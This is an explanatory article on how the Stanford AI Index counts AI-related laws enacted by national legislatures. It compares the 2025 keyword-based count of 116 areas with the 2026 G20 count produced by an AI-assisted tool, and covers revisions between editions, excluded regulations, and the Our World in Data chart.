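# The AI Index count of AI-related laws passed each year

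## What is counted, and the main figures

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual report of data on artificial intelligence. The report includes a count of the AI-related laws that national legislatures enact each year. In the 2025 edition, the count covers 116 countries and territories and rises from 1 law in 2016 to 40 in 2024. The 2026 edition replaces this with a count for only the G20 group of large economies, which rises from 0 in 2016 to 11 in 2025.

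Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition of the Index, which first came out in 2017. The project began within the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term Stanford study of AI and its effects on society. Its co-chairs are Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Most of the steering committee are academics, but Anthropic, Google and JPMorgan Chase each have someone on it. The Index's data comes partly from its own staff and partly from outside partners. Staff compiled the law count themselves through the 2025 edition, and for the 2026 edition they worked with Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital policy changes.

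The count appears in the chapter on policy and governance, next to series on US state laws, US federal regulations and public spending on AI. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) tracked mentions of AI in the US Congressional Record and in parliamentary proceedings, but its table of contents has no entry for enacted laws. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) introduced the count for 25 countries, with 1 law in 2016, 18 in 2021 and 55 in total over the six years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) widened the search to 127 countries and gave 37 laws for 2022. The 2022 and 2023 editions put the law count first among the chapter's highlights, but the 2025 and 2026 editions do not include it in theirs.

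### Bills, laws and legislatures

The charts have titles such as "AI-related bills passed into law", while the text beside them mostly uses "AI-related laws". The two phrases mean the same thing here. A bill is a proposal before a legislature. It is enacted, or becomes a law, once the legislature has approved it and any final formal step is complete, such as a president's signature or, in the United Kingdom, royal assent. The count includes only enacted bills.

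Most bills never become law. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 221 AI-related bills proposed in the US Congress in 2024 and 4 passed, so a count of proposals would be more than fifty times as large for the United States. Proposals also grew faster. Between 2021 and 2024 they rose by 70%, from 130 to 221, while the number of laws passed rose from 3 to 4.

The AI Index uses a deliberately loose definition of "AI-related". Through the 2025 edition, a law qualified if its text contained the phrase "artificial intelligence" or its translation, even if AI was not the main subject. One law from 2024 amends Latvia's rules on election campaigning to require a clear notice on AI-generated content in paid campaign material. Another, from Austria, amends two older acts on media and telecommunications and in doing so sets up a national service centre for AI with €700,000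 a year. Each adds one to the total. An omnibus law, which bundles many separate measures, also counts once, however many of those measures concern AI.

The count also includes only laws passed by national legislatures, such as the US Congress or the Portuguese parliament. It excludes laws passed by US state legislatures, which enacted 131 AI-related laws in 2024 that belong to a separate series. The methods appendix to the 2025 edition limits the global count to "state-level" bodies, but "state" here evidently means a sovereign state, since the 2022 edition has "national" in the same place.

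The count also excludes laws passed by supranational legislatures, which make law for several countries at once. It therefore omits the EU's AI Act, probably the best-known AI law in the world, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes obligations that depend on the risk a system poses. The European Union is not one of the 116 areas that the Index's staff searched, so the Act is not among the 40 laws counted for 2024. Stanford HAI hopes to include supranational rules in a future edition. The 2026 ranking again covers only countries, although the EU is itself a member of the G20. However, the 2026 edition's examples of AI legislation include Italy's Law 132/2025, which sets up a national framework in line with the AI Act.

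The annual count is the number of AI-related laws enacted in one calendar year, and the cumulative count is the total from 2016 up to a stated year. For the United States in the 2025 edition, the annual count for 2024 is 4 and the cumulative count is 27. The cumulative count can fall only if a law is removed because of repeal, so its line on a chart keeps rising even in years when legislatures pass fewer AI-related laws than the year before.

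### The 2025 edition: 116 geographic areas

Across all the places it searched, the AI Index found one AI-related law passed in 2016, 30 in 2023 and 40 in 2024. The 2024 count was a third higher than the 2023 count and the second highest in the series, behind 2022. The chart labels only the 2024 point, so there is no printed figure for 2022. It must be above 40, and is probably in the forties because the last mark on the vertical axis is 45.

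The cumulative count for 2016 to 2024 is 204 laws. Subtracting the three years with exact figures leaves 133 laws for the six years from 2017 to 2022. If between 41 and 49 of those were passed in 2022, the previous five years total between 84 and 92, or about 17 or 18 a year. The annual count therefore rises to a peak in 2022, falls by at least 11 in 2023 and recovers most of that drop in 2024. The summary "from 1 to 40" gives the correct endpoints but omits the dip in 2023.

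By the end of 2024, 39 of the 114 countries the Index covers had enacted at least one AI-related law. The Index also covers Hong Kong and Macao, which it lists separately because they are not officially recognised countries, for a total of 116. The 114 include territories such as Greenland, Guam, Gibraltar and the Isle of Man, so the Index's own term, "geographic area", is safer than "country".

Russia passed the most AI-related laws in 2024, with 7. Belgium and Portugal followed with 5 each, and the United States with 4. Those four countries account for 21 of the year's 40 laws. Hong Kong, Latvia, South Korea and the United Kingdom had 2 each.

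The order is different in the cumulative count. The United States leads with 27 laws, followed by Portugal and Russia with 20 each, Belgium with 18 and South Korea with 13. China, Germany and Japan have 4 each, fewer than the Philippines with 6 and just above Andorra with 3. Few people who follow AI policy would expect this ranking, which is a reason not to treat the count as a measure of how much a country does about AI.

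### The 2026 edition: G20 countries

The newer count, in the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, covers only the G20 countries and uses a different method. Software finds and classifies the laws, and the Index's staff check the result. By this count, the G20 countries enacted no AI-related laws in 2016 and 11 in 2025. The examples Stanford HAI describes are mostly laws that focus on AI. Japan's act promotes AI research and use and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, and South Korea's framework act is the legal basis for that government's AI policy as a whole. The US example, the Take It Down Act, makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them.

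The United States is again first in the cumulative count, with 25 laws from 2016 to 2025, and South Korea is second with 17. France and Japan have 10 each, Italy 9, the United Kingdom 6, Germany and Russia 5 each, Brazil 3 and Australia 2. Argentina, Canada, China and India have 1 each. These fourteen totals add up to 96.

The 11 laws passed in 2025 were almost certainly not a record. Only the last point on the chart has a label, but the axis runs up to 16, which makes little sense if no year went above 11. The totals also suggest an earlier peak. If 11 of the 96 laws date from 2025 and none from 2016, then 85 were passed in the eight years from 2017 to 2024. At no more than 11 laws a year, the maximum for those years would be 88, so the G20 countries would have had to go from no laws in 2016 to at least 8 in 2017, and then stay at or very near 11 every year until 2024. Stanford HAI describes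 legislative activity since 2016 as rising, which does not fit such a plateau. At least one earlier year must have been higher, perhaps with about 15 or 16 laws, though the printed figures don't show which year.

The table sets out the annual counts from both editions, as far as exact or approximate figures are in print.

| Year | 2025 edition: 116 geographic areas | 2026 edition: G20 countries |
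|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 0 |
| 2017 to 2021 | no printed figures | no printed figures |
| 2022 | more than 40 | no printed figure |
| 2023 | 30 | no printed figure |
| 2024 | 40 | no printed figure |
| 2025 | after the end of the series | 11 |
| Cumulative count | 204 (2016 to 2024) | 96 (2016 to 2025, sum of country totals) |

The two columns are separate series, and it is a mistake to join them. Putting 11 after 40 would suggest that AI lawmaking collapsed in 2025, but the 11 comes from fewer countries and a different method. Limiting the older series to G20 countries does not make them comparable either. Nine G20 countries appear in the older edition's cumulative ranking, with 101 laws between them by the end of 2024, while the newer edition counts only 96 for the whole G20 a year later. The United States drops from 27 laws to 25 despite the extra year, and Russia from 20 to 5, while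 Japan rises from 4 to 10.

Our World in Data, a website that republishes statistics on global problems, takes only the cumulative totals from the AI Index. Its *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) has one number for each G20 country it lists and no yearly series. An earlier version of the page, *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025), used totals from the 2025 edition of the AI Index, so a country's number can differ depending on when a reader looked it up.

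## How a law gets into the count

Stanford HAI describes the keyword search behind the older, 116-area count in the methods appendix to the 2025 edition.

### The search

The AI Index's staff search the full text of legislation, so a single mention of AI deep inside a long act is enough for the act to be counted. The appendix describes the sources they search as the websites of congresses and parliaments, but some of its links lead elsewhere. The links for Argentina and Latvia go to official gazettes, which publish government decrees and notices alongside laws. Belgium's link goes to a justice ministry database, and Russia's goes to Garant, a private legal information service.

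The staff keep only enacted national laws from the results, but one Belgian entry for 2024 seems to break this rule. It is a royal decree that sets up a committee of officials from ministries and public institutions to advise the federal government on AI. The king and his ministers issue royal decrees, and parliament does not vote on them. Stanford HAI includes the decree in a sample of AI-related legislation passed into law that year and calls it an act. The decree may have got in because the search was not limited to laws. The link printed with the entry reproduces a search for "intelligence artificielle" in the justice ministry's database, apparently with no filter for document type, while the link for the French law in the same sample has a filter for laws only.

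If other decrees entered the count the same way, Belgium's totals of 5 laws in 2024 and 18 since 2016 overstate how many laws its parliament passed. Stanford HAI also compares the number of laws with the number of mentions of AI in parliamentary proceedings. The two generally rise together, but Belgium, Portugal and Russia, all near the top of the law count, are exceptions. Decrees in the databases are one possible explanation, though the 2025 edition doesn't give enough detail to test it.

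### Amendments, repeals and omnibus laws

When a legislature adds AI to an existing law, the AI Index staff count that law under the year of the addition. France's Law 2021-1382, on access to cultural works online, dates from October 2021. It merged two media regulators to form Arcom and strengthened measures against online piracy. In 2024 another law, 2024-449, amended it to let Arcom use AI in its monitoring, so the staff count the 2021 law under 2024. France has only one entry for that year, so they do not seem to count the amending law separately.

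The Latvian and Austrian entries for 2024 are amending laws rather than the older laws they amend, probably because of the databases used. A gazette publishes an amending law as a separate document, while a consolidated database, such as the French one, merges the changes into the older law. The total is usually the same, since adding AI to a law adds one to the 2024 count either way. It could differ when one amending law adds AI to several older laws. The Austrian law amends two acts and counts once, but a search of the consolidated texts might have returned two results.

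Dating laws this way makes the counts for recent years higher than dating them by original passage would. That is reasonable for tracking when legislatures addressed AI, since the French law had no AI provision in 2021. The rule is less clear for a law that already mentioned AI. It covers provisions "added or amended" after enactment, but only "when relevant", so if parliament rewrote a 2018 law's AI provision in 2023, the law might or might not move to 2023. Moving it would lower the 2018 count and raise the 2023 count.

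The staff also leave out laws that a legislature has since repealed, so the figure for 2019 may be lower than the number of AI-related laws passed that year. If a parliament passed such a law in 2019 and repealed it in 2024, the law would be counted in an edition compiled in 2023 but not in one compiled in 2025. The figure for 2019 would then fall by one even though neither search was wrong. Older laws have had more time to be repealed, so this rule probably makes the rise since 2016 look slightly steeper than it was.

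Omnibus laws, which combine many bills into one, lower the total. Stanford HAI's example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the large defence policy law that the US Congress passes each year. Congress folds some smaller AI bills into the act. Five such bills would add five to the US count if they passed separately, but they add only one as part of the act. Comparisons between countries therefore depend partly on whether each legislature passes AI bills separately or combines them.

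### False inclusions and false omissions

A false inclusion is a law in the count that is barely about AI. The French law comes close, since it mainly covers piracy and media regulation and mentions AI as one tool the regulator may use. Other laws may mention AI in a preamble or a list of research priorities without requiring anyone to do anything about it.

A false omission is a law about AI that the search misses, which can happen when drafters write "automated decision", "algorithm" or "deepfake" and never use "artificial intelligence". The US Take It Down Act, which covers AI-generated intimate images, contains the phrase because its definition of a "digital forgery" lists artificial intelligence among the ways to make one. If the list had named only "software" and "machine learning", which it also includes, a phrase search would have missed the law. For US states, the AI Index added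 laws from an outside tracker even if they lacked the phrase, but the appendix describes no such check for countries.

Translation causes further omissions. In Russian, both words of the phrase for "artificial intelligence" change their endings with grammatical case, so a search engine that matches only the exact form will miss some uses. Good legal databases allow for this, but not all of the 116 areas have one. For Poland, the appendix links to Monitor Polski, a gazette of resolutions and orders. Poland publishes its statutes in a different gazette, so a search of Monitor Polski alone would find none of them.

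The 116 areas include Nauru and Tuvalu but not Indonesia, Pakistan or Nigeria, which are three of the six most populous countries in the world. Peru is also missing, although it passed a law in 2023 to promote the use of AI. A blank on the map therefore means that a country was not covered, not that it had no AI laws. Even a zero may only mean that the database was hard to search.

The count's error rate has probably changed over time, which would distort the trend. If instead a fifth of the laws in every year were false inclusions, the count would be too high but its growth rate would be right. AI has become a common topic in legislatures. Across 75 geographic areas, the number of sessions that mentioned it rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and has grown more than ninefold since 2016. As more legislators talk about AI, more of them are likely to mention it in laws about something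 else, which inflates the count. Some may also write "artificial intelligence" where they would once have written "automated processing", which raises the count further by reducing false omissions.

A made-up split shows how much passing mentions could matter. If 6 of the 30 laws from 2023 and 16 of the 40 from 2024 mentioned AI only in passing, each year would have 24 laws with real AI content, and passing mentions would account for the whole increase. The 2025 edition doesn't give the actual split. An effect that large in one year seems unlikely, but more frequent passing mentions could explain a substantial part of the rise over the eight years from 2016 to 2024.

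### What falls outside

Much of the law that governs AI comes from bodies other than national legislatures, and the count leaves it out even when it is binding. The clearest case is the EU's AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states without a vote in their parliaments. Its first bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for providers of general-purpose models followed in August, but neither added to the total for Germany or France. National laws that accompany the Act do count, as Italy's 2025 law shows, so the Act may eventually affect the numbers through smaller national laws.

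China's low total has a similar cause. In March 2025, Chinese regulators issued final rules requiring clear labels on AI-generated content, according to Stanford HAI's timeline of that year's AI policy. The rules are binding in a very large market, but they aren't counted because China's legislature did not pass them.

In the United States, the count excludes executive orders and agency regulations. The AI Index tracks these separately, by searching for the same phrase in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. In 2024 it found 59 AI-related federal regulations, up from 25 in 2023, while Congress passed 4 AI-related laws. Some of the 59 have large effects. For example, a Treasury rule requires Americans to notify the government of certain investments in AI and other sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", and prohibits others.

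*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study that classifies AI regulation around the world, compares five frameworks chosen partly for their legal force and global influence: the EU AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, China's interim measures on generative AI, and bills from Canada and Brazil. None of them could have added to the AI Index's count through 2024, because the EU is supranational, the US and Chinese texts came from the executive, and neither bill had become law.

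### One law, one point

Each law adds one to the count, however much or little it does. The newer G20 count has the same limitation, so South Korea's framework act and Japan's promotion act each count as one, the same as the much narrower US Take It Down Act.

The count also does not distinguish laws that promote AI from laws that restrict it. A year in which 11 countries subsidised AI would look the same as a year in which 11 countries banned some use of it, and a law that removed restrictions would also add one. Some laws both promote and restrict AI, such as South Korea's act, whose full name *Comparing Apples to Oranges* gives as the Act on the Development of AI and Establishment of Trust. A higher count therefore does not necessarily mean more regulation of AI.

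Under the 2025 edition's rules, a legislature's total could fall even as it gave AI more attention. If it replaced five scattered laws with one comprehensive act, the five repealed laws would disappear from the counts for earlier years and the new act would add one.

### AGORA and the case for a simple rule

The main alternative is to have people read the laws. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues at Georgetown and Purdue universities do this for AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that they describe in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (2024). AGORA includes a document if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI. A law on autonomous vehicles or synthetic media can qualify without using the phrase "artificial intelligence", but a law that mentions AI only in passing or in its statement of findings does not qualify.

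AGORA also splits omnibus laws. Its staff divide each National Defense Authorization Act into separate entries for the parts that deal with AI, and leave out the rest. They would probably treat the French law similarly, with an entry only for the provision on Arcom's use of AI. AGORA also covers regulations and executive orders, and it keeps documents that are no longer in force, such as Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which it marks as defunct.

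This approach avoids many of the keyword rule's errors, but it is slow. By July 2024 the archive had 168 fully annotated documents, 140 of which were all or part of a US federal law or regulation. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the archive is skewed towards US and English-language documents. An annual count for 116 geographic areas would need far more people, able to read dozens of languages between them.

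Whether a law is counted also depends on judgement. One person normally decides whether a document belongs in AGORA, consulting colleagues on hard cases. The project tested how well its annotators agree by giving 21 documents to two separate pairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.83, with some topics as low as 0.43. But the test covered only the labels, such as "bias" or "transportation", that annotators attach to documents already in the archive. It did not measure agreement on which documents to include, which would matter most for a count.

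The keyword rule avoids this problem. It is simple, and two people who search the same database on the same day should get the same results. Nobody has to decide whether a Portuguese law is "substantively" about AI, and the standard can't drift as the staff change. The rule also takes little enough work to apply in many countries every year. This makes it useful for a rough picture of when and where AI began to appear in national law, but the results aren't equally reliable everywhere because the databases differ between countries. For a question about one country, such as how many laws now impose duties on AI developers, an archive like AGORA is better where its coverage is complete.

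### The "Super Intelligence" order

A count based on a phrase could also change if governments stopped using the phrase. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

The order is unlikely to have much effect on the count of laws for now, because it binds the executive branch and Congress writes the statutes. According to the law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order applies to official correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory material, and leaves existing laws unchanged. It also defines the new term by reference to the definition of "artificial intelligence" in US law. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among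 federal agencies* that Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative, expects Congress to keep the old term except for systems at or near superintelligence in the usual sense. That is one opponent's view, but the sponsors' summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also uses the old term. It defines artificial superintelligence as a kind of "artificial intelligence system", so a phrase search would probably find the law if it passed.

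The risk would grow if Congress changed the statutory term. The order calls for the president's science adviser to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence". The deadline is 60 days, or 28 November 2026, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Congress adopted such a definition and replaced the old phrase throughout federal law, a keyword search might miss new US laws, and older ones too if the staff searched updated texts. The effect on the global total would still be limited, since the United States accounted for only 4 of the 40 laws in 2024, and the staff could search for both terms.

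The separate count of US federal regulations is more exposed to a change in terminology, because agencies write those documents themselves. Existing regulations keep their wording, but a new one that used only "Super Intelligence" would not appear in a Federal Register search for "artificial intelligence". A sudden drop in the count after 2026 could therefore reflect the new vocabulary rather than less regulation of AI.

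## Why the numbers change between editions

Each edition of the AI Index gives a new series starting in 2016 instead of adding one year to the previous series, so the figures for past years also change. Up to the 2025 edition, they changed because the sample of countries differed and because later searches found additional laws. The 2026 edition used a different method.

### Coverage and revisions, 2022 to 2025

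| Edition | Coverage | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25 countries | 18 | – | – | – | 55 |
| 2023 | 127 countries | no printed figure | 37 | – | – | 123 |
| 2024 | 130 geographic areas | 30 | 39 | 28 | – | 148 or 152 |
| 2025 | 116 geographic areas | no printed figure | more than 40 | 30 | 40 | 204 |

The largest expansion came in the 2023 edition, which went from 25 countries to 127. The 2022 edition had 55 laws through 2021, and the 2023 edition had 86 for the same years (its total of 123 minus the 37 passed in 2022), so the extra countries added only about 31 laws. Stanford HAI found AI-related laws in just 31 of the 127 countries.

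Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) expanded coverage to 128 countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao, and attributed the differences from earlier reports to this larger sample. The larger sample can't explain all the differences, because totals also changed for countries that the Index already covered. South Korea had 5 laws through 2022 in the 2023 edition and passed 3 more in 2023, which makes 8, but the 2024 edition lists 11. For Spain and the United Kingdom, the 2024 edition's totals are each one lower than the same calculation gives. The staff probably found Korean laws they had missed earlier, and repeals could explain the two small decreases, but Stanford HAI does not discuss individual countries.

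The 2024 edition also contains an inconsistency. The yearly totals in one of its charts, which covers 2016 to 2023, add up to 152 laws, but the text gives 148. Laws from Hong Kong and Macao do not explain the difference, because they are included in the overall tally, according to a footnote.

For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI cut the sample to 116 areas because of problems accessing some countries' legislative databases, and again attributed the changed numbers to the sample. But a smaller sample should lower the total, and without the 40 laws from 2024, the 2025 edition has 164 laws through 2023, at least 12 more than the 2024 edition had for the same years. The additional laws must come from places that stayed in the sample. Russia's total rose by 3 more than its 2024 laws account for, and the totals for Belgium and France by 1 more each. Some of these laws may have reached the online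 databases only after the previous year's search.

The figure for 2022 rose from 37 to 39 and then to more than 40, and the figure for 2023 rose from 28 to 30. The first count for a year therefore seems to be slightly too low. The 40 laws counted for 2024 might have become about 42 in the next edition, but the method changed in 2026, so there is no second figure to compare.

Revisions can be much larger in other series. Stanford HAI also counts legislative sessions that mention AI, and its figure for 2023 fell 28%, from 2,175 in the 2024 edition, which covered 80 countries, to 1,557 in the 2025 edition, which covered 75 areas.

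### The change of method in 2026

Digital Policy Alert, the AI Index's partner for the 2026 count, is a project of the St.Gallen Endowment, a Swiss organisation. It started in April 2021, according to the University of Zurich's *The Digital Policy Alert*. Its main product is a database of government action on the digital economy, covering all branches of government and topics from data protection to taxation. Fritz and Giardini (2025) write in *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* that the database follows policies through their whole life cycle in more than 50 markets.

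The G20 count can't simply be an extract from this database, because the count starts in 2016 and the database covers government action only since 2020. The database also includes regulations and enforcement decisions, which the count leaves out. The methods appendix to the 2026 edition describes a separate tool, the AI Legislation Tracker, which searches legislative websites directly. The database's inclusion rules therefore may not apply to the count.

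As Stanford HAI explains in the appendix, the tool works in four stages:

1. An AI agent operates a web browser and visits a fixed list of legislative websites. On each site it searches for several terms in the local language, including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm", and collects the pages that seem to contain legislation.
2. Google's Gemini model reads the full text of each page. It judges whether the text is AI-relevant legislation and whether it is a law, a regulation, a strategy or some other kind of document. The tool discards anything below a set level of relevance.
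3. Gemini reads the remaining texts again and records details such as the sectors affected, the responsible agencies and whether the law is in force or only proposed. The bill number and title help to remove duplicates.
4. Gemini copies out the passages that support its classification, so that a person can check them.

The AI Index's staff then review every law that the tool has included.

The extra search terms should reduce the number of laws wrongly left out under the old single-phrase search, and the relevance test should reduce the number wrongly included. Classifying documents by type should also keep out decrees like the Belgian one counted for 2024.

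The appendix does not give the relevance threshold, so an outsider can't reproduce the result by applying the same rule. A later version of Gemini might also classify the same law differently, which would change the numbers for past years even if no legislature had acted. Staff review the laws that the tool included, but the appendix describes no later step that would catch a law Gemini wrongly discarded at the second stage. The tool records every page it visited and how it classified it, so an auditor could check the discarded pages, but would have to download them again because the tool stores the full text only of pages that passed.

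The restriction to G20 countries removes several of the most active legislatures in the old count. Portugal, Belgium and Spain, which are not G20 members, had 49 of the 204 laws, almost a quarter. Digital Policy Alert's database covers all EU member states, so its usual coverage does not explain the restriction. Running the new tool on many more national websites may have been too much work for the first year.

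### The same countries under both methods

Nine G20 countries have a printed total in both editions.

| Country | 2025 edition, 2016 to 2024 | 2026 edition, 2016 to 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 | −2 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 | +4 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| France | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 | +1 |
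| China | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Total | 101 | 88 | −13 |

The total falls by 13 even though the newer edition covers an extra year. The gap over the same period is probably larger, because the G20 countries passed 11 laws in 2025 and up to 11 of the 88 may date from that year. Through 2024, the count for these nine countries is therefore between 77 and 88 under the new method, compared with 101 under the old one.

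Russia accounts for more than the whole decrease, since the total for the other eight countries rises from 81 laws to 83. The old count includes 7 Russian laws for 2024 alone, more than the new count includes for Russia over ten years. Japan and South Korea gain 10 laws between them, partly offset by the 7 that the United Kingdom and China lose.

Stanford HAI says only, in a footnote, that the numbers may differ because the methodology has changed and the charts are limited to G20 countries. The G20 restriction can't affect a comparison of countries that appear in both editions, so of the two reasons, only the change in methodology could explain those differences. The text beside the charts describes Russia as having passed very little "AI-specific" legislation, which suggests that a law must do more than mention AI once to be counted.

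Any more detailed explanation is inference. A stricter test would explain why some countries lost laws, and the additional search terms would explain why others gained them. We can make a rough estimate of how many laws a stricter test would remove from the 2024 edition, in which Stanford HAI graded each law's relevance to AI as low, medium or high. It graded 53 of the 152 laws, or 35%, as low, meaning that they only mentioned AI in passing. If the new method had removed 35% of the laws in these nine countries and added none, about 66 of the 101 would be left. The actual figure is at least 77, so the new search probably also found laws that the old one had missed.

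This doesn't fully explain Russia, whose count fell by at least three-quarters. Russian laws may mention AI in passing more often than other countries' laws do. The old search may also have picked up documents that were not laws, since it used a private legal database for Russia, or the new tool may have had trouble with the Russian websites. A list of the individual laws behind each total would settle the matter, but neither edition prints one.

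### How fast did the count grow?

The rise from 1 law in 2016 to 40 in 2024 is an average growth rate of about 59% a year, because the count grew 40-fold over eight yearly steps and the eighth root of 40 is about 1.59. This rate depends heavily on the single law from 2016. If the staff had found a second law for that year, the rate would be 45%. If they had found none, the rate could not be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. The new G20 series has this problem because it starts at 0.

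A later starting year produces very different results. The 2024 edition is the most useful for checking this because it has a figure for every year and separates the laws by relevance.

| Year | All AI-related laws | Passing mention only | Medium or high relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2018 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| 2019 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 2020 | 26 | 8 | 18 |
| 2021 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
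| 2022 | 39 | 18 | 21 |
| 2023 | 28 | 8 | 20 |

The number of AI-related laws passed each year grew by an average of 61% a year from 2016 to 2023, but the average falls to 17% when measured from 2018 and to less than 3% when measured from 2020. The rates differ because most of the growth happened before 2021, when the numbers were very small.

The last column is more informative than the total. The number of laws with substantial AI content doubled in 2020 and then stayed between 18 and 21 for four years. The total rose by 9 in 2022 and fell by 11 in 2023, and laws that mention AI only in passing account for 8 of that rise and 10 of that fall. The 2022 peak is therefore a poor measure of how much legislatures were doing about AI.

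The grades depend on the staff's judgement. A high-relevance law is mainly about AI, like the US AI Training Act of 2022, which set up AI training for government staff who handle purchasing. A medium-relevance law has significant AI provisions but a broader purpose, like the annual US defence policy act. Someone else might move a few laws between the low and medium grades, but many would have to move to turn the plateau into strong growth. No year had more than 4 high-relevance laws.

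The 2024 edition also sorted the laws of medium or high relevance into "expansive" ones, which build up a country's AI capabilities, and "restrictive" ones, which limit how people use AI. A law could be both or neither. Restrictive laws rose from 5 in 2020 to 8 in 2023, while expansive laws fell from 16 to 13. Stanford HAI describes this as a growing shift towards restriction. That direction is plausible, but each count changed by only three laws. The 2025 edition drops both the relevance ratings and the expansive/restrictive labels, so we can't tell whether the 40 laws of 2024 ended the plateau or mostly mentioned AI in passing.

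The increase from 30 laws in 2023 to 40 in 2024 could easily be chance, despite being large as a percentage, because the counts are so small. If 70 laws fell into two years at random, with equal odds for each year, a split at least as uneven as 40 and 30 would occur about 28% of the time. Real counts probably vary more, since a new government or a public scandal can lead to several laws at once, and a bill that passes in January instead of December moves to a different year.

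Much of the difference can also come from one country. Russia passed 7 laws in 2024 and, according to the 2024 edition, 1 in 2023, so it may account for as many as 6 of the 10 additional laws. Russia's total also shrank the most under the new method.

Acceleration is a stronger claim than growth because it requires the yearly increases to get larger. The rise in 2024 only partly reversed the drop in 2023, and showing a faster trend would take several more years of data from the same method. The change in 2026 ended the series before those years could be added.

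### The Our World in Data chart

Many readers see the AI Index's figures on Our World in Data, which updated its chart in April 2026. The update changed the definition below the title, though the title itself changed only from "as of 2024" to "as of 2025". The 2025 version used the keyword definition. The 2026 version describes the figure as the number of AI-related laws enacted in G20 countries, and credits Digital Policy Alert as well as the AI Index.

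Our World in Data also changed its notes for readers. The 2025 version had two, one on omnibus laws and one on the 116 geographic areas. The 2026 version has five, which explain the automated search and the role of AI in reading the texts, and warn that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. That warning is an improvement, but none of the notes mentions that the method is new or that the figures are not comparable with those in the 2025 version. The web address stayed the same, so a link in an article from 2025 now leads to the new data.

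In the data behind the chart, Our World in Data stores the totals through 2025 under the year 2024. The latest update didn't introduce this offset, since the 2025 version stored the totals through 2024 under 2023. The offset was still there in June 2026. It makes no difference to someone reading the title, but it can mislead someone who downloads the data. Anyone who combines the two versions by year will get 27 laws for the United States in 2023 and 25 in 2024, which wrongly suggests that Congress repealed two.

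The second oddity is that Indonesia is missing from the dataset. The G20 has 19 member countries, besides the European Union and the African Union, and the dataset lists 18 of them. Fourteen have at least one law in the AI Index's ranking. The other four, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, are not in the ranking, so they presumably have zero. Indonesia is in neither the dataset nor the ranking. Either the AI Index's data did not include it or Our World in Data lost it in processing. Either way, the dataset has no figure for Indonesia, which is different from a count of zero.

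Our World in Data seems never to have published the annual count. Before it added dates to the title of *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016*, the chart's page listed its other charts on AI. These included annual series on subjects such as patents, investment and conference attendance, but none on laws. The title of an earlier dataset, which survives as Baselight's *Number Of AI-Related Bills Passed Into Law By Country, 2016–22*, also suggests totals by country.

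## Counting AI laws in the United States

The AI Index's global count leaves out US state laws, which Stanford HAI reports as a separate series. That series starts with 1 law in 2016 and reaches 49 in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025.

The global count compares national legislatures, so adding US state laws would be unfair unless the staff also searched the laws of German Länder, Canadian provinces and other subnational governments. But US states control much of criminal law, insurance and the running of elections, which the national parliament handles in a country like France. A French law against deepfakes would therefore add one to the global count, while the same law in Texas would add nothing. The boundary is also slightly odd because the 116 areas in the 2025 edition include two US territories, Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands, so a law from Guam's legislature would count even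 though one from California's would not.

In 2024, the 50 states together passed more than three times as many AI-related laws as the 40 that the AI Index found across all 116 areas. California alone passed 22, while Russia, which had the highest national count, passed 7. California also passed the most laws from 2016 to 2025, with 62, compared with 28 in Maryland, 25 in Virginia and 24 in Utah. About two-thirds of all the state laws date from 2024 and 2025.

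### The AI Index's state method

For the 2025 edition, the staff ran the same search for "artificial intelligence" on the final texts of laws from all 50 states. They then added AI-related laws from a tracker run by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation for clients, even if those laws never used the phrase. In a footnote to the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI describes only the phrase search and acknowledges that it probably captures only part of state AI policy.

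The series looks continuous, although some older laws should have dropped out if the staff had applied a phrase-only rule to every year. The state map's figures add up to 265 laws in the 2025 edition and 416 in the 2026 edition. The difference is 151, one more than the 150 laws reported for 2025. No state's total fell. The totals for California, Texas and New York rose by 20, 12 and 10, matching the numbers Stanford HAI gives for those states in 2025, so their older totals did not change.

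Either the footnote omits a step that the staff still carry out, or the series includes MultiState's extra laws up to 2024 but not in 2025. In the second case, the 2025 count of 150 is slightly too low to compare with the 2024 count of 131.

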